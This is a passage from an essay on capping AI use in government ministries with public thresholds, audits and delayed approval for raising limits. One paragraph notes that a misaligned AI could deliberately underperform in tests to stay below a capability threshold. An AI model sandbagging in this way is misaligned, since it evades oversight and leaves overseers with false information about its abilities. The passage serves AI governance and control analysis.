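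A public limit also encourages people to stay just below it. This is partly a success, because a ministry that keeps its AI at 29% has still accepted a cap. But the AI's influence may still grow in ways the rule doesn't measure, such as through officials who sign whatever it recommends. If many ministries report figures just below 30%, auditors know where to plant errors in the AI's recommendations to test whether officials catch them. Auditors can announce the limit but keep the timing of inspections secret.

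A misaligned AI could try to stay below a limit too. OpenAI recognises that a model may deliberately underperform in tests, which would make a threshold based on its abilities unreliable. It would be harder for an AI to fake a count of contracts in a register it can't alter.

The strongest practical objection is that thresholds may block useful systems. If the ministry's AI prevents blackouts, freezing it could do harm. That is a good reason for an alarm to lead first to a review and a halt to expansion, while the AI continues its current work. The committee should then be able to approve a higher limit if the evidence supports it.

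But the easier it is to raise a limit, the less it protects anyone. A partial solution is to adapt the rule suggested earlier for presidential term limits, that no change may benefit the president in office at the time. A ministry could allow higher limits only after a delay of, say, a year, and only with the approval of people who don't use the system. A good AI would then sometimes have to wait for authority it could have used well. This delay is easiest to accept early, while the ministry still employs people who can do the work without the AI.
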